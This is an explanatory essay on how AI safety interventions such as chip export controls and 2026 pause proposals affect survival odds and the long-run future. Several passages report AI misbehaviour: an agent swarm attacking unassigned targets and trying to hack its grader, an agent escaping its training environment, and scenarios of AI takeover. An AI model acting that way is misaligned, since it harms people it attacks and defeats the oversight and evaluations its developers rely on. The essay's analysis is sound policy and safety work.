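# How common AI safety interventions affect human survival and the long-run future

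## Survival effects and trajectory effects defined

AI safety is research and policy aimed at keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing severe and lasting harm. Common interventions include pauses in AI development, government control over the chips that AI models run on, interpretability research (the study of how models work inside), tests for dangerous abilities, safety culture within AI companies, and policies on whether developers may publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. Any of these can change the odds that humanity gets through this century without a permanent catastrophe. They can also change who holds power afterwards and what those people value, which affects how good the future is if humanity gets through.

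Chip export controls have both survival and trajectory effects. Suppose the United States keeps its most advanced AI chips from reaching China, and American developers stay well ahead as a result. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that such a lead could make the world safer because the leader can slow down at the crucial time, when AI systems have begun to drive AI research themselves, without being overtaken by a rival. The essay also warns that plans of this kind could leave the world with a single extremely powerful entity and a higher risk of autocracy. That entity could be a government or company whose power nobody else can check. The size of this danger depends on the design, and Forethought prefers versions in which several companies share power within the leading country or a coalition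 of democracies holds the lead together.

An intervention has a survival effect if it changes the odds that humanity survives, and a trajectory effect if it changes how good the future is given that humanity survives. Its profile consists of both effects, with a direction, a rough size and a level of confidence for each. The export controls have a mixed profile because their survival effect looks good but their trajectory effect could easily be bad. Their sign (whether they are good or bad on balance) depends on how much each effect is worth.

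An existential catastrophe, on the standard definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, causes the premature extinction of the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently ruins most of its chances of a good future. Human extinction is the obvious case, but a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might also qualify. Lock-in is a broader term. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, uses it to mean that civilisation enters, or starts to slide towards, a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. A lock-in can be good, bad or middling.

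AI takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over the future against human wishes, whether or not they kill anyone. Power concentration means a small group, a company or a state gaining control that others can no longer check. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It is a central defence against takeover, but it does not determine whose goals the systems pursue, so a perfectly aligned system controlled by a dictator would do what the dictator wants.

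### The SF model

Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), subtitled "The Basic Case for Better Futures", expresses the two effects mathematically. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote it with Philip Trammell to accompany the essay series *Better Futures*. In their formula, the value of the future is approximately S × F. S (Surviving) is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. F (Flourishing) is the expected value of the future given survival, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

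The derivation starts from a scale. Value here means the difference that Earth-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe. Total extinction scores 0. A best feasible future scores 1, and "best feasible" means a future at the 99.99th percentile of one's own probability distribution over how well things could go. By the ordinary rule for expected values, the future is then worth

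P(survival) × EV(future, given survival) + P(no survival) × EV(future, given no survival).

MacAskill and Trammell define a failure to survive as an event by 2100 that locks in a value of zero, so the second term of the sum is zero. But a civilisation that reaches 2100 could still perish in 2300, and nearly all the value at stake lies later than that. They therefore assume that nothing anyone does today can change the odds of surviving those later centuries. The odds then multiply the value of every option by the same constant, which doesn't affect the ranking, so they can be dropped to leave S × F. The benefit of an intervention that mainly made the 2300s safer would therefore not be counted in S or F.

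MacAskill and Trammell replace literal survival in the formula with "survival*", which holds as long as nothing has happened to essentially guarantee a future of near-zero value. They count a future as near zero if it lies within 0.1 percentage points of zero on the scale where a best feasible future is 100%. This cut-off is a stipulation, which they defend as a natural way to capture how people already use the phrase "existential catastrophe". S is the probability of survival* this century. They avoid the literal version because, if "not surviving" meant a future worth exactly zero, hardly any AI takeover would qualify, since on many moral views a future run by misaligned AI would contain at least some small thing of value. Nearly everything that longtermists (people who give priority to the very long-run effects of their actions) now do would then count as work on F.

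Suppose that S is 80% and F is 10%. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.001, to the value of the future, while raising F by one point adds 0.01 × 0.80, or 0.008. One point of F is therefore worth eight times as much as one point of S. This ratio is S divided by F, so an extra point is worth more in whichever factor is further from its ceiling. Forethought also compares the effects of removing 1% of the remaining shortfall in each factor. The shortfall is 90 points in F and 20 in S, so by this measure the advantage of F grows to 36 to one.

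The ratio of eight depends on the values chosen for S and F, and MacAskill and Trammell regard a wide range as reasonable. With S at 65% and F at 50% the ratio falls to 1.3, and with S at 99% and F at 1% it rises to 99. Published estimates of risk give some guidance on S. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill's plain-language introduction to the series, cites a forecast of about 4% for human extinction from the prediction site Metaculus, 1% from a survey of superforecasters, and 16% for all existential risk this century from the philosopher Toby Ord. The low value of F, which is the main reason the ratio is high, rests on philosophical argument in two companion essays. MacAskill also concedes that the argument fails for readers who think catastrophe very likely. Somebody who puts S at 10% and F at 50% should value a point of S five times as much as a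 point of F.

The ratio doesn't measure how much work it takes to gain a point. Forethought guesses that work on F is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on S but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two roughly cancel, and it calls tractability the least certain part of its case. The ratio also leaves out the possibility that worlds in need of rescue are badly run in other ways. Finally, the model rests on the assumption that F is positive. On some suffering-focused views, which prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness, the expected future may be worse than nothing, in which case a higher S does harm.

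To say how much of an intervention's value comes through each factor, one needs a way to split it. *Beyond Existential Risk* supplies a formula, which in the notation of the SF model reads

change in value = (S₁ − S₀) × F₀ + S₁ × (F₁ − F₀),

where 0 marks the baseline and 1 marks the world with the intervention. The first part is the value that comes from changing the odds of catastrophe. The second comes from changing how good the future is without one, and S₁ multiplies it because a better future is worth something only if humanity lives to see it.

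The paper's main illustration is Strong World Government, a hypothetical case in which advanced bioweapons let small terrorist groups kill everyone on Earth. If the world's governments merge into one strong government, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. The merger also reduces cultural and moral diversity and locks in more authoritarian control, which makes the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If bioterrorism is the only threat and F₀ is set to 1, the first part of the formula is +0.01 and the second is −0.05. The merger therefore reduces the value of the future by 4%, even though it makes extinction less likely. The numbers are invented, but the case shows that a policy can completely succeed at preventing a catastrophe and still be a mistake.

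### From extinction risk to trajectory change

For a long time, the people who thought hardest about the far future focused much more on the first factor. Bostrom proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that anyone acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The reasoning was that the future could be so large that even a tiny reduction in the chance of losing it outweighs almost anything else.

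Beckstead's philosophy dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), argued that what matters most is doing what is best for the general trajectory along which our descendants develop. The term "trajectory change" spread from this work. It first covered any lasting shift in civilisation's course, with preventing extinction as the extreme case. Later writers narrowed it to lasting changes that come about other than by preventing an existential catastrophe, and this narrower sense distinguishes trajectory effects from survival effects. To count, a change has to last, matter morally, and not have been coming anyway. Inventing the light bulb a little early fails the last test, since somebody else would have invented it soon after. The United States Constitution is a better candidate, because a particular group of men wrote it, it could easily have come out differently,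 and later generations have found it hard to amend.

Bostrom defended the older focus by arguing that existential risk is most useful as a concept if likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. If nearly every civilisation that survives ends up close to the best possible, F can hardly change and only S deserves attention. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this claim Dichotomy and considers three reasons to believe it. One is that any decent civilisation might drift towards the ideal over time. The paper's counterexample is an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out.

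A second reason is that value may have a low upper limit, which most surviving futures would come near. But if there is no lower limit, terrible futures could still differ enormously in value. The last reason is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than nearly all others, so that a future that misses it is close to worthless. The paper takes no position on this, but argues that different groups may divide the resources of space among themselves. The value of the future could then fall anywhere between almost nothing and almost the best possible, depending on how large a share goes to a group that puts it to the best use. This is the strongest objection to Dichotomy, because it holds even if the best use is thousands of times better than the others, and even if many civilisations drift towards the ideal.

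Opinion among longtermists seems to have moved the same way. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, a forum post, describes a shift in focus over the past few years from events that would kill everyone to dangers such as extreme power concentration. The post calls the shift puzzling, notes that little has been written to justify it, and suggests that some of the causes may be sociological. The shift is therefore a weak argument for taking F seriously, and the case for doing so has to rest on whether trajectory effects are real and lasting.

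Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, offers a way to compare the two kinds of effect directly. Picture a graph with time along the bottom and the value of humanity at each moment up the side. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve, and the value of an action is the area between the old curve and the new one. Ord describes four idealised changes:

- An advancement shifts the curve to the left, so that everything happens a little earlier.
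- A speed-up compresses the curve horizontally, so that everything happens at a faster rate from now on.
- A gain raises the curve by a fixed amount at every time.
- An enhancement raises the curve by a fixed proportion at every time.

Enhancements matter most here because improving the values or institutions that guide humanity before they lock in would act like an enhancement. Reducing near-term existential risk has almost exactly the same mathematical form. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, or 1.0125, which has the same effect as permanently making every future moment 1.25% more valuable. At F = 10%, a 1.25% improvement raises F by an eighth of a percentage point, so this one-point gain in survival gives the same eight-to-one ratio as before. Both effects scale with how long humanity lasts and how good its average moment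 is, so those two huge unknowns cancel when we compare the effects.

### Where AI takeover belongs

AI takeover, the case that AI safety researchers worry about most, is also the hardest to place under S or F. MacAskill has written that in most worlds where AI disempowers humanity the human species continues, and that in essentially all of them AI still spreads to the stars. On this view there will be a long-term future either way, and AI safety concerns who guides it. That seems to put takeover under F, but MacAskill's supplement puts takeover by valueless AI under S. The two statements are compatible because they use different meanings of survival, but a reader who confuses those meanings will misclassify takeover, the largest item on the list.

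In March 2025 the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, held a week-long debate on whether extra effort does more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction or by improving the futures in which "we" survive. *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* defined "our" as referring to Earth-originating intelligent life, so a future in which conscious AI systems killed every human and then led good lives would not count as extinction. One commenter put the chance of human extinction at perhaps one in three if misaligned AI takes over, and said the answer to the debate depended on how the organisers classified takeovers that leave people alive. In the week's *Discussion Thread*, a participant named Owen argued that existential risk from AI almost entirely concerns the value of futures where "we" survive, even if all humans die. Another participant found the definition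 so far from common sense that they ignored it and voted on the everyday meaning.

The organiser suggested fixing the definition by counting takeover by morally valuable AI as survival and takeover by unconscious, valueless AI as extinction. A participant objected that this builds a moral judgement into the definition, so people who disagree about what is valuable would also disagree about whether extinction had happened. The participant also objected that an AI system with a little value in one small part would be hard to classify. Survival* has the first problem too, because it depends on a judgement of value, but its 0.1-point threshold provides a rule for classifying such a system.

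Defining catastrophe as human extinction would avoid moral judgement, but it would exclude similarly bad outcomes in which humanity survives. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points this out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, though she accepts that extinction is a useful concept. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a superintelligent AI that creates a future of near-zero value but preserves *Homo sapiens* much as humans have preserved the giant panda. The definitions differ as follows.

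| Outcome | Human extinction? | End of Earth-originating intelligent life? | Survival* lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills all humans and spares other species | Yes | Only if no intelligent species evolves later | Only if no later civilisation achieves much |
| AI kills all humans and fills space with worthless structures | Yes | No, unless only conscious AI counts | Yes |
| AI keeps some humans alive in a near-worthless future | No | No | Yes |
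| Conscious AI replaces humans and lives well | Yes | No | No |
| A permanent dictatorship achieves 3% of the best feasible value | No | No | No, but F is low |

Survival* follows value more closely than the other two do, but it can still classify the same work as having either a survival effect or a trajectory effect. Suppose that the chance of AI takeover is 20%, that a future after takeover would reach 2% of the best feasible value, that a future without one would reach 10%, and that nothing else threatens humanity. Two per cent is above the threshold, so S is 100% and F is 8.4%, the weighted average of the two outcomes. A project that cuts the chance of takeover by one point has no survival effect, and its whole benefit, 0.08 points of value, comes from raising F. In conversation, people often round the value of the takeover future down to zero. S then drops to 80%, F rises to 10%, and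 the same project has a pure survival effect worth 0.1 points. The rounding changes the project's estimated value by only 0.02 points but reclassifies its whole benefit from a trajectory effect to a survival effect.

Aliens raise an odder version of the problem. Forethought thinks that if Earth produced no spacefaring civilisation, aliens might well settle this region of space and might put it to good use. An AI that spread worthless structures through the region would crowd them out. The difference that Earth-originating life made to the universe would then be strongly negative rather than near zero, so the takeover would count as survival*. MacAskill and Trammell avoid this by instead measuring value relative to a takeover by non-sentient AI with a pointless goal, such as making paperclips. This works, but it also makes clear that no deep fact settles what counts as survival*, and that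 they chose a definition to match the way people already talk.

Preventing AI takeover counts as a survival effect when the AI would leave a near-worthless future, and as a trajectory effect when its values would leave something better. The benefit should be counted only once. One debate participant found it unsurprising that the same work could help in both ways, since a serious car crash is bad both for the chance of dying and for the quality of life afterwards. Better alignment could likewise prevent the worst takeovers and improve the values of the AI systems that gain influence.

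### Changes that only shift when things happen

Some interventions change only when future events happen, not which events happen. The purest case would be a policy that delayed every step of AI development by a year and changed nothing else. In Ord's terms, this is an advancement in reverse, and its value depends on what eventually brings humanity to an end.

If an outside event such as the sun burning out ends humanity at a fixed date, then advancing progress by a year replaces one year at today's level of value (v_now) with an extra year at the final level (v_end). The benefit is (v_end − v_now) × 1 year, and a year's delay loses the same amount. If humanity's own activities bring about the end, such as through a dangerous technology, then advancing progress by a year also brings the end a year closer. The advance then only removes a year at today's level, and a delay adds one. Ord concludes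 in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that not knowing which case holds undermines the general argument for advancing progress.

Either way, pure changes in timing matter little compared with changes in S and F, because their value doesn't grow as humanity's future gets longer. If humanity lasts a million years, which is typical for a species, then a one-year advancement is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near term. Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve.

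So when an intervention delays something important, nearly all of its long-run value or harm has to come from what people do with the extra time or what happens to them in the meantime. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists postponing irreversible decisions as one way to improve the future, alongside improving the decisions themselves, because a later decision may involve more deliberation or different decision-makers. If the same people would make the same choice a year later, postponement achieves very little. The extra year may also expose people to other dangers, which Ord's simplest model leaves out.

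### What a profile has to answer

An intervention's profile consists of the answers to five questions: how does it change S, who gains or loses control, whose values gain influence, how reversible is the effect, and what is the intervention being compared with?

The mechanism needs to be a chain of steps that someone could check. "Export controls reduce existential risk" is too vague to assess. "Export controls widen a lead, the leader uses the lead to slow down, and the slower pace gives researchers time to fix alignment problems" has three steps, and any of them can fail. If the leader never slows down, for example, the wider lead gives researchers no extra time. Writing out the chain also shows which catastrophe the intervention addresses, and so whether it can affect S.

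Control of AI matters because an advantage in AI could become an advantage in everything else. Forethought argues that whichever company, country or group of countries controls superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might grow into something like a world government. AI labour could soon make up more than 99% of the economy, and the governing board of the project that built the AI would probably make the final decisions about what it does. This scenario depends on AI systems being able to speed up AI research very quickly without more hardware. If they can't, rivals will have longer to catch up. The possibility is still a reason to ask which organisations any safety measure would strengthen.

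Whose values gain influence is a separate question, since two groups with equal power could want very different things. A permanent dictator might produce anything from a wonderful future to a horrific one. AI systems' own values can also shape the future. Forethought's supplement suggests choosing what AI is aligned with so that the future is still good even if alignment fails and the AI takes control. The effect on values is usually the hardest part of a profile to fill in, because it requires judging which values are better, and people who agree on every fact about an intervention may still disagree about that.

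A trajectory effect is harder to reverse than an ordinary political change. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that advanced AI could make some changes last, whereas sceptics hold that the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade, as even those of wars and empires do. An AI system can copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and reload an old version to check that its goals haven't drifted, so it could enforce a constitution for as long as civilisation lasts. The allocation of star systems could be just as permanent if they are easy to defend against attackers from light-years away. Both mechanisms are speculative, but neither requires a change made today to be permanent on its own. In the paper's example, a dictator secures power for 10 years, uses those years to gain 20 more, and reaches advanced AI before the 20 are up.

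The same reasoning makes exit clauses valuable. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began in the 1960s under explicitly interim agreements. Negotiations over definitive agreements opened after five years, and these came into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. An intervention with a built-in expiry date has a smaller trajectory effect than a permanent one that shifts the same amount of power, unless somebody uses the interim to entrench themselves.

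An intervention's effects also depend on the baseline it is compared with. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares each action with wasting the time or money under one's control, which suits a donor choosing between grants. For a government policy, the baseline has to be what would have happened without it. Ord warns that many apparently lasting improvements would have come along later anyway. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first probably only made it happen sooner. The choice of baseline can even reverse an intervention's profile. Export controls on chips might buy time for safety work compared with unrestricted sales, but compared with an agreement between the United States and China to slow down together, they could mean both a faster race and a narrower distribution of power.

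## Pausing or slowing frontier AI

Delaying frontier AI by a year does little for the long-run future unless somebody uses the year well. A proposal to slow down therefore has to settle who stops, what makes them stop, and what must happen before they start again. Four designs settle these points differently:

- In a unilateral delay, one company or one country slows down whatever its rivals do.
- In a conditional pause, developers carry on until a model crosses a danger threshold, then stop until they can show that their safeguards are good enough.
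- In a verified international halt, every country that could build frontier AI stops at the same time, and each can check on the others.
- In a permanent ban, the law forbids some kind of AI system and sets no date for lifting the prohibition.

Actual proposals often mix these designs. For example, a 2026 American bill combines a temporary pause, a permanent ban and a search for an international agreement.

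### The proposals of 2026

An open letter called for a pause as early as 2023, but in 2026 the heads of leading AI companies began asking for some kind of slowdown themselves. One reason was a security breach in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that the agents attacked targets that nobody had assigned and that were unrelated to their task. Agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the system that graded its work. The attacks hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. His other reason for slowing down is that AI has advanced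 much faster since about the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

In July, 1,134 employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had already made a similar call for limits in a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

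Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He instead proposes "pacing", in which companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, while outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. His plan has three steps: evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

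Part 2 would slow development by requiring a company to wait 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The government could also block a training run or a release that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic, which dropped an earlier commitment to pause unilaterally, has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks.

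OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Part 2. It calls for a conditional pause in which AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. As Constantin points out, they don't say where the first threshold should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

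*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the most restrictive plan. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and review processes in place. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. It defines superintelligence to include systems that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems that exceed it or could disempower humanity. Matching human performance is a low bar for superintelligence, and a strict regulator might find that existing models are already close to it.

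Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies endorse the bill, but that it faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress.

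### How much time the proposals would buy

Amodei thinks that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models display many of the problems researchers need to solve. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they gained even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities and spent it on alignment.

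His speed limit would probably gain much less time than that. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated its effect with a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. In the table, the first two columns of results come from Lifland and the last from Gould and Bostock.

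| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The total delay can be longer than a single wait because each new model brings another wait. It stays modest because researchers keep working during each wait with the best model they already use, which is only slightly weaker. Both sets of estimates depend on the same group's modelling, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, and Lifland is very uncertain about his. He also generously assumed that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Even so, 126 days is only about a third of the shortest extension that Amodei thinks would greatly help.

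The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had earlier described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h when the driver ought to stop, but after reading Part 2 he thinks 85 would have been more accurate. The comparison leaves out what researchers can learn on the way. If studying each model makes the edge easier to see, driving slowly has some value, though very little at 85 km/h.

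Whether a short delay helps much depends on how long alignment will take. Amodei says the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, but grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so on his view Americans probably cannot get enough time without an international agreement.

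Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China's government seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, while trying to slow China down. This plan starts with a unilateral delay, but most of its value comes from the chance of a verified halt. If the negotiations fail, the United States loses whatever part of its lead the pause used up.

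### How a pause could backfire

The AI researcher Nora Belrose set out the classic case against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), an essay written when GPT-4 was the most capable model. She argued that a pause would make catastrophe more likely by forcing alignment researchers to test their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models, raising the chance of a sudden jump in capabilities once the pause ended, and pushing research underground or into countries with looser rules.

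Amodei's comparison with bacteria supports her first point about 2023, but in 2026 the same reasoning favours a pause. If researchers learn most from models that can scheme, cheat and hack, they have much more to learn during a pause now than they did in 2023. Part of her worry still applies. If the next generation differs in kind from this one, safety methods that work on current models may fail on it, and a pause would delay researchers in finding that out.

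The second problem is called overhang. While training stops, manufacturers keep making chips and researchers keep finding better algorithms, so the first company to resume can catch up all at once. Using a model, Lifland estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, without stopping other research, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company would make up more than 90% of the lost time. He thinks the model slightly understates the delay, but the result still supports Belrose's mechanism.

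A pause can reduce an overhang by covering research as well as training runs, which is one reason Lifland prefers limits on the computing power that companies devote to AI research. Regulators can also lift the restrictions in stages, so that nobody can use several years of accumulated chips at once. Anthropic's six-week delay includes neither measure, but a law or treaty could include both.

It is harder to prevent AI development from moving elsewhere. If one company or country halts alone, the work can continue in others. An international halt would leave developers no obvious place to move, but it creates a prisoner's dilemma in which each government would like the others to stop while it continues in secret. A false accusation of cheating could cause a conflict, and a government that cheated undetected could build the world's most dangerous system without outside scrutiny. A halt therefore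 needs ways to verify compliance, such as tracking AI chips, and whether it makes catastrophe less likely depends largely on how reliable those methods are.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists further ways a pause could do harm. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when a pause would help. A badly designed rule could add paperwork and slow useful applications without reducing the serious risks. A pause would also prolong the world's exposure to existing AI and to dangers unrelated to AI, some of which more advanced AI could have helped reduce. Bostrom concedes that a call for a pause can do good even if it fails, for example by leading governments to fund safety research as a more acceptable alternative.

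### Bostrom's timing model

Most of Bostrom's paper is about how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence, given that some will die in the meantime. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease deciding when to have a risky operation.

The simplest version of his model has three inputs. Without superintelligence, people have on average 40 more years to live. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The launch also has a probability x of killing everybody at once. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, then launching gives people longer lives on average whenever

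(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%.

A more realistic version lets people wait while safety work reduces the risk. One row of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that the risk falls by 10% of its current level each year:

| Risk if launched today | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best delay | None | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |

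A single threshold explains the whole row. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400, or about 0.07%). Let k be the continuous rate at which the risk shrinks, which is about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year. Waiting a little longer brings a benefit proportional to k × x, the fall in risk, plus m₁, a small allowance for the time people spend alive while they wait. It costs m₀ × (1 − x), the chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded. The benefit and the cost are equal when

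x = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k) ≈ 0.0243 / 0.130 ≈ 18.6%.

So people should wait until the risk has fallen to 18.6% and then launch. This takes about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%. A risk of 5% is already below the threshold, so there is no reason to wait. If safety work halves the risk each year instead, the threshold falls to about 3.4%, because each year of waiting removes more of the risk.

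Bostrom then adds a preference for earlier benefits, a better quality of life after launch, and aversion to risk. He also divides the future into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have AGI (artificial general intelligence, which here can mean any AI powerful enough to transform the world). Phase 2 is a pause between having the system and deploying it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest early in Phase 2, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it in their work.

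In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20%. The risk falls by 10% a year until AGI arrives, then at an annual rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the year after that, and more slowly from then on. If nobody can change when AGI arrives, the best pause after its arrival lasts 3.6 months. If people can also speed up its arrival, the best strategy, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

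Bostrom's recommendation to hurry rests on his decision to count only people alive today. For them, ordinary deaths are the main harm from delay. Those deaths don't lower S, the probability of survival, but waiting does lower S through other dangers that could cause an existential catastrophe in the meantime. Replacing ordinary mortality with an invented rate of 0.1% a year for these dangers, and maximising the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch, lowers the acceptable risk from 18.6% to about 0.9%. With a starting risk of 20%, the best delay grows from eight months to 29 years. Bostrom left the analysis from this impersonal perspective for future work, but he notes that his earlier research showed that even very long delays could be best on such a view. He warns that the model does not by itself imply any particular policy, because nobody controls the date of AGI and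 attempts to change it have side effects.

Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, finds these caveats inadequate. He argues that Bostrom must take responsibility for publishing the case for speed first and leaving future generations for a later paper, since misaligned AI may destroy everything before the second paper appears. He also objects that the model counts people's wellbeing but ignores most of their preferences. He guesses that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom also says nothing about consent, and Häggström thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

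The objection to counting only existing people matters most for long-run questions, because changing that restriction can lengthen the best delay from months to decades. The objection about preferences needs survey evidence. The demand for consent is reasonable, but Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch, so a majority that votes to wait also decides for a minority who will die before the cures arrive.

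### Who leads afterwards, and with what values

A company that pauses alone lets its rivals catch up or pull further ahead. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained, and Altman and Brockman say the pause hurt the company's competitive position. If the rivals that benefit are less careful or less accountable, a unilateral pause can fail to make the world safer and also make the long-run future worse.

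A waiting period that binds every company would roughly preserve who is ahead. Amodei presents this as an advantage, because developers would get time for safety work without losing their commercial position and the United States would keep its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic, which Amodei runs, is winning the race he wants to slow. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. Casar similarly objects that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk. A public agency would address both objections, but it would hold a lot of power over AI.

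Unlike a waiting period, the capability ceiling in OpenAI's scheme would stop the leading company at the threshold while those behind it caught up. Power would then spread more widely, which fits Altman and Brockman's view that competition helps prevent its concentration. But several companies could end up waiting at the same threshold, and none would have a lead that gave it time for extra caution once the limit rose. A ceiling may therefore improve F but somewhat reduce S.

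A pause's exemptions could matter more than its main rule. Bostrom warns that a pause with a national security exemption would push AI work from civilian companies into the military. He expects this could make the work less transparent, put more emphasis on destructive uses, and raise the risk of AI-assisted coups. Cheating on a treaty would similarly give the lead to whichever government was most willing to break its word.

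The best argument that a slowdown would improve the long-run trajectory is that it would give institutions more time to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. Parliaments, courts and diplomats would not speed up to match. At ten times the pace, the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would shrink to about 31 hours. This is a reason to slow down the intelligence explosion in particular, the period when AI systems drive rapid advances in AI, because that is when people would make the largest number of lasting decisions. They would have more time to think about who controls superintelligence, how to divide the resources of space, and what rights to give digital minds. The argument applies even if alignment turns out to be easy.

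But extra time doesn't guarantee better values. Amodei expects it to allow public deliberation, and Häggström's majority could use it to give or withhold consent. Bostrom worries that a pause might cause a recession and a loss of hope, leading people to see the world as a fight over limited resources. Campaigning over the pause could also polarise opinion so much that sensible compromise becomes impossible. These are all conjectures, but the case for better deliberation seems stronger for a pause of a year or two than for one of several decades, because a short pause is less likely to do serious economic damage.

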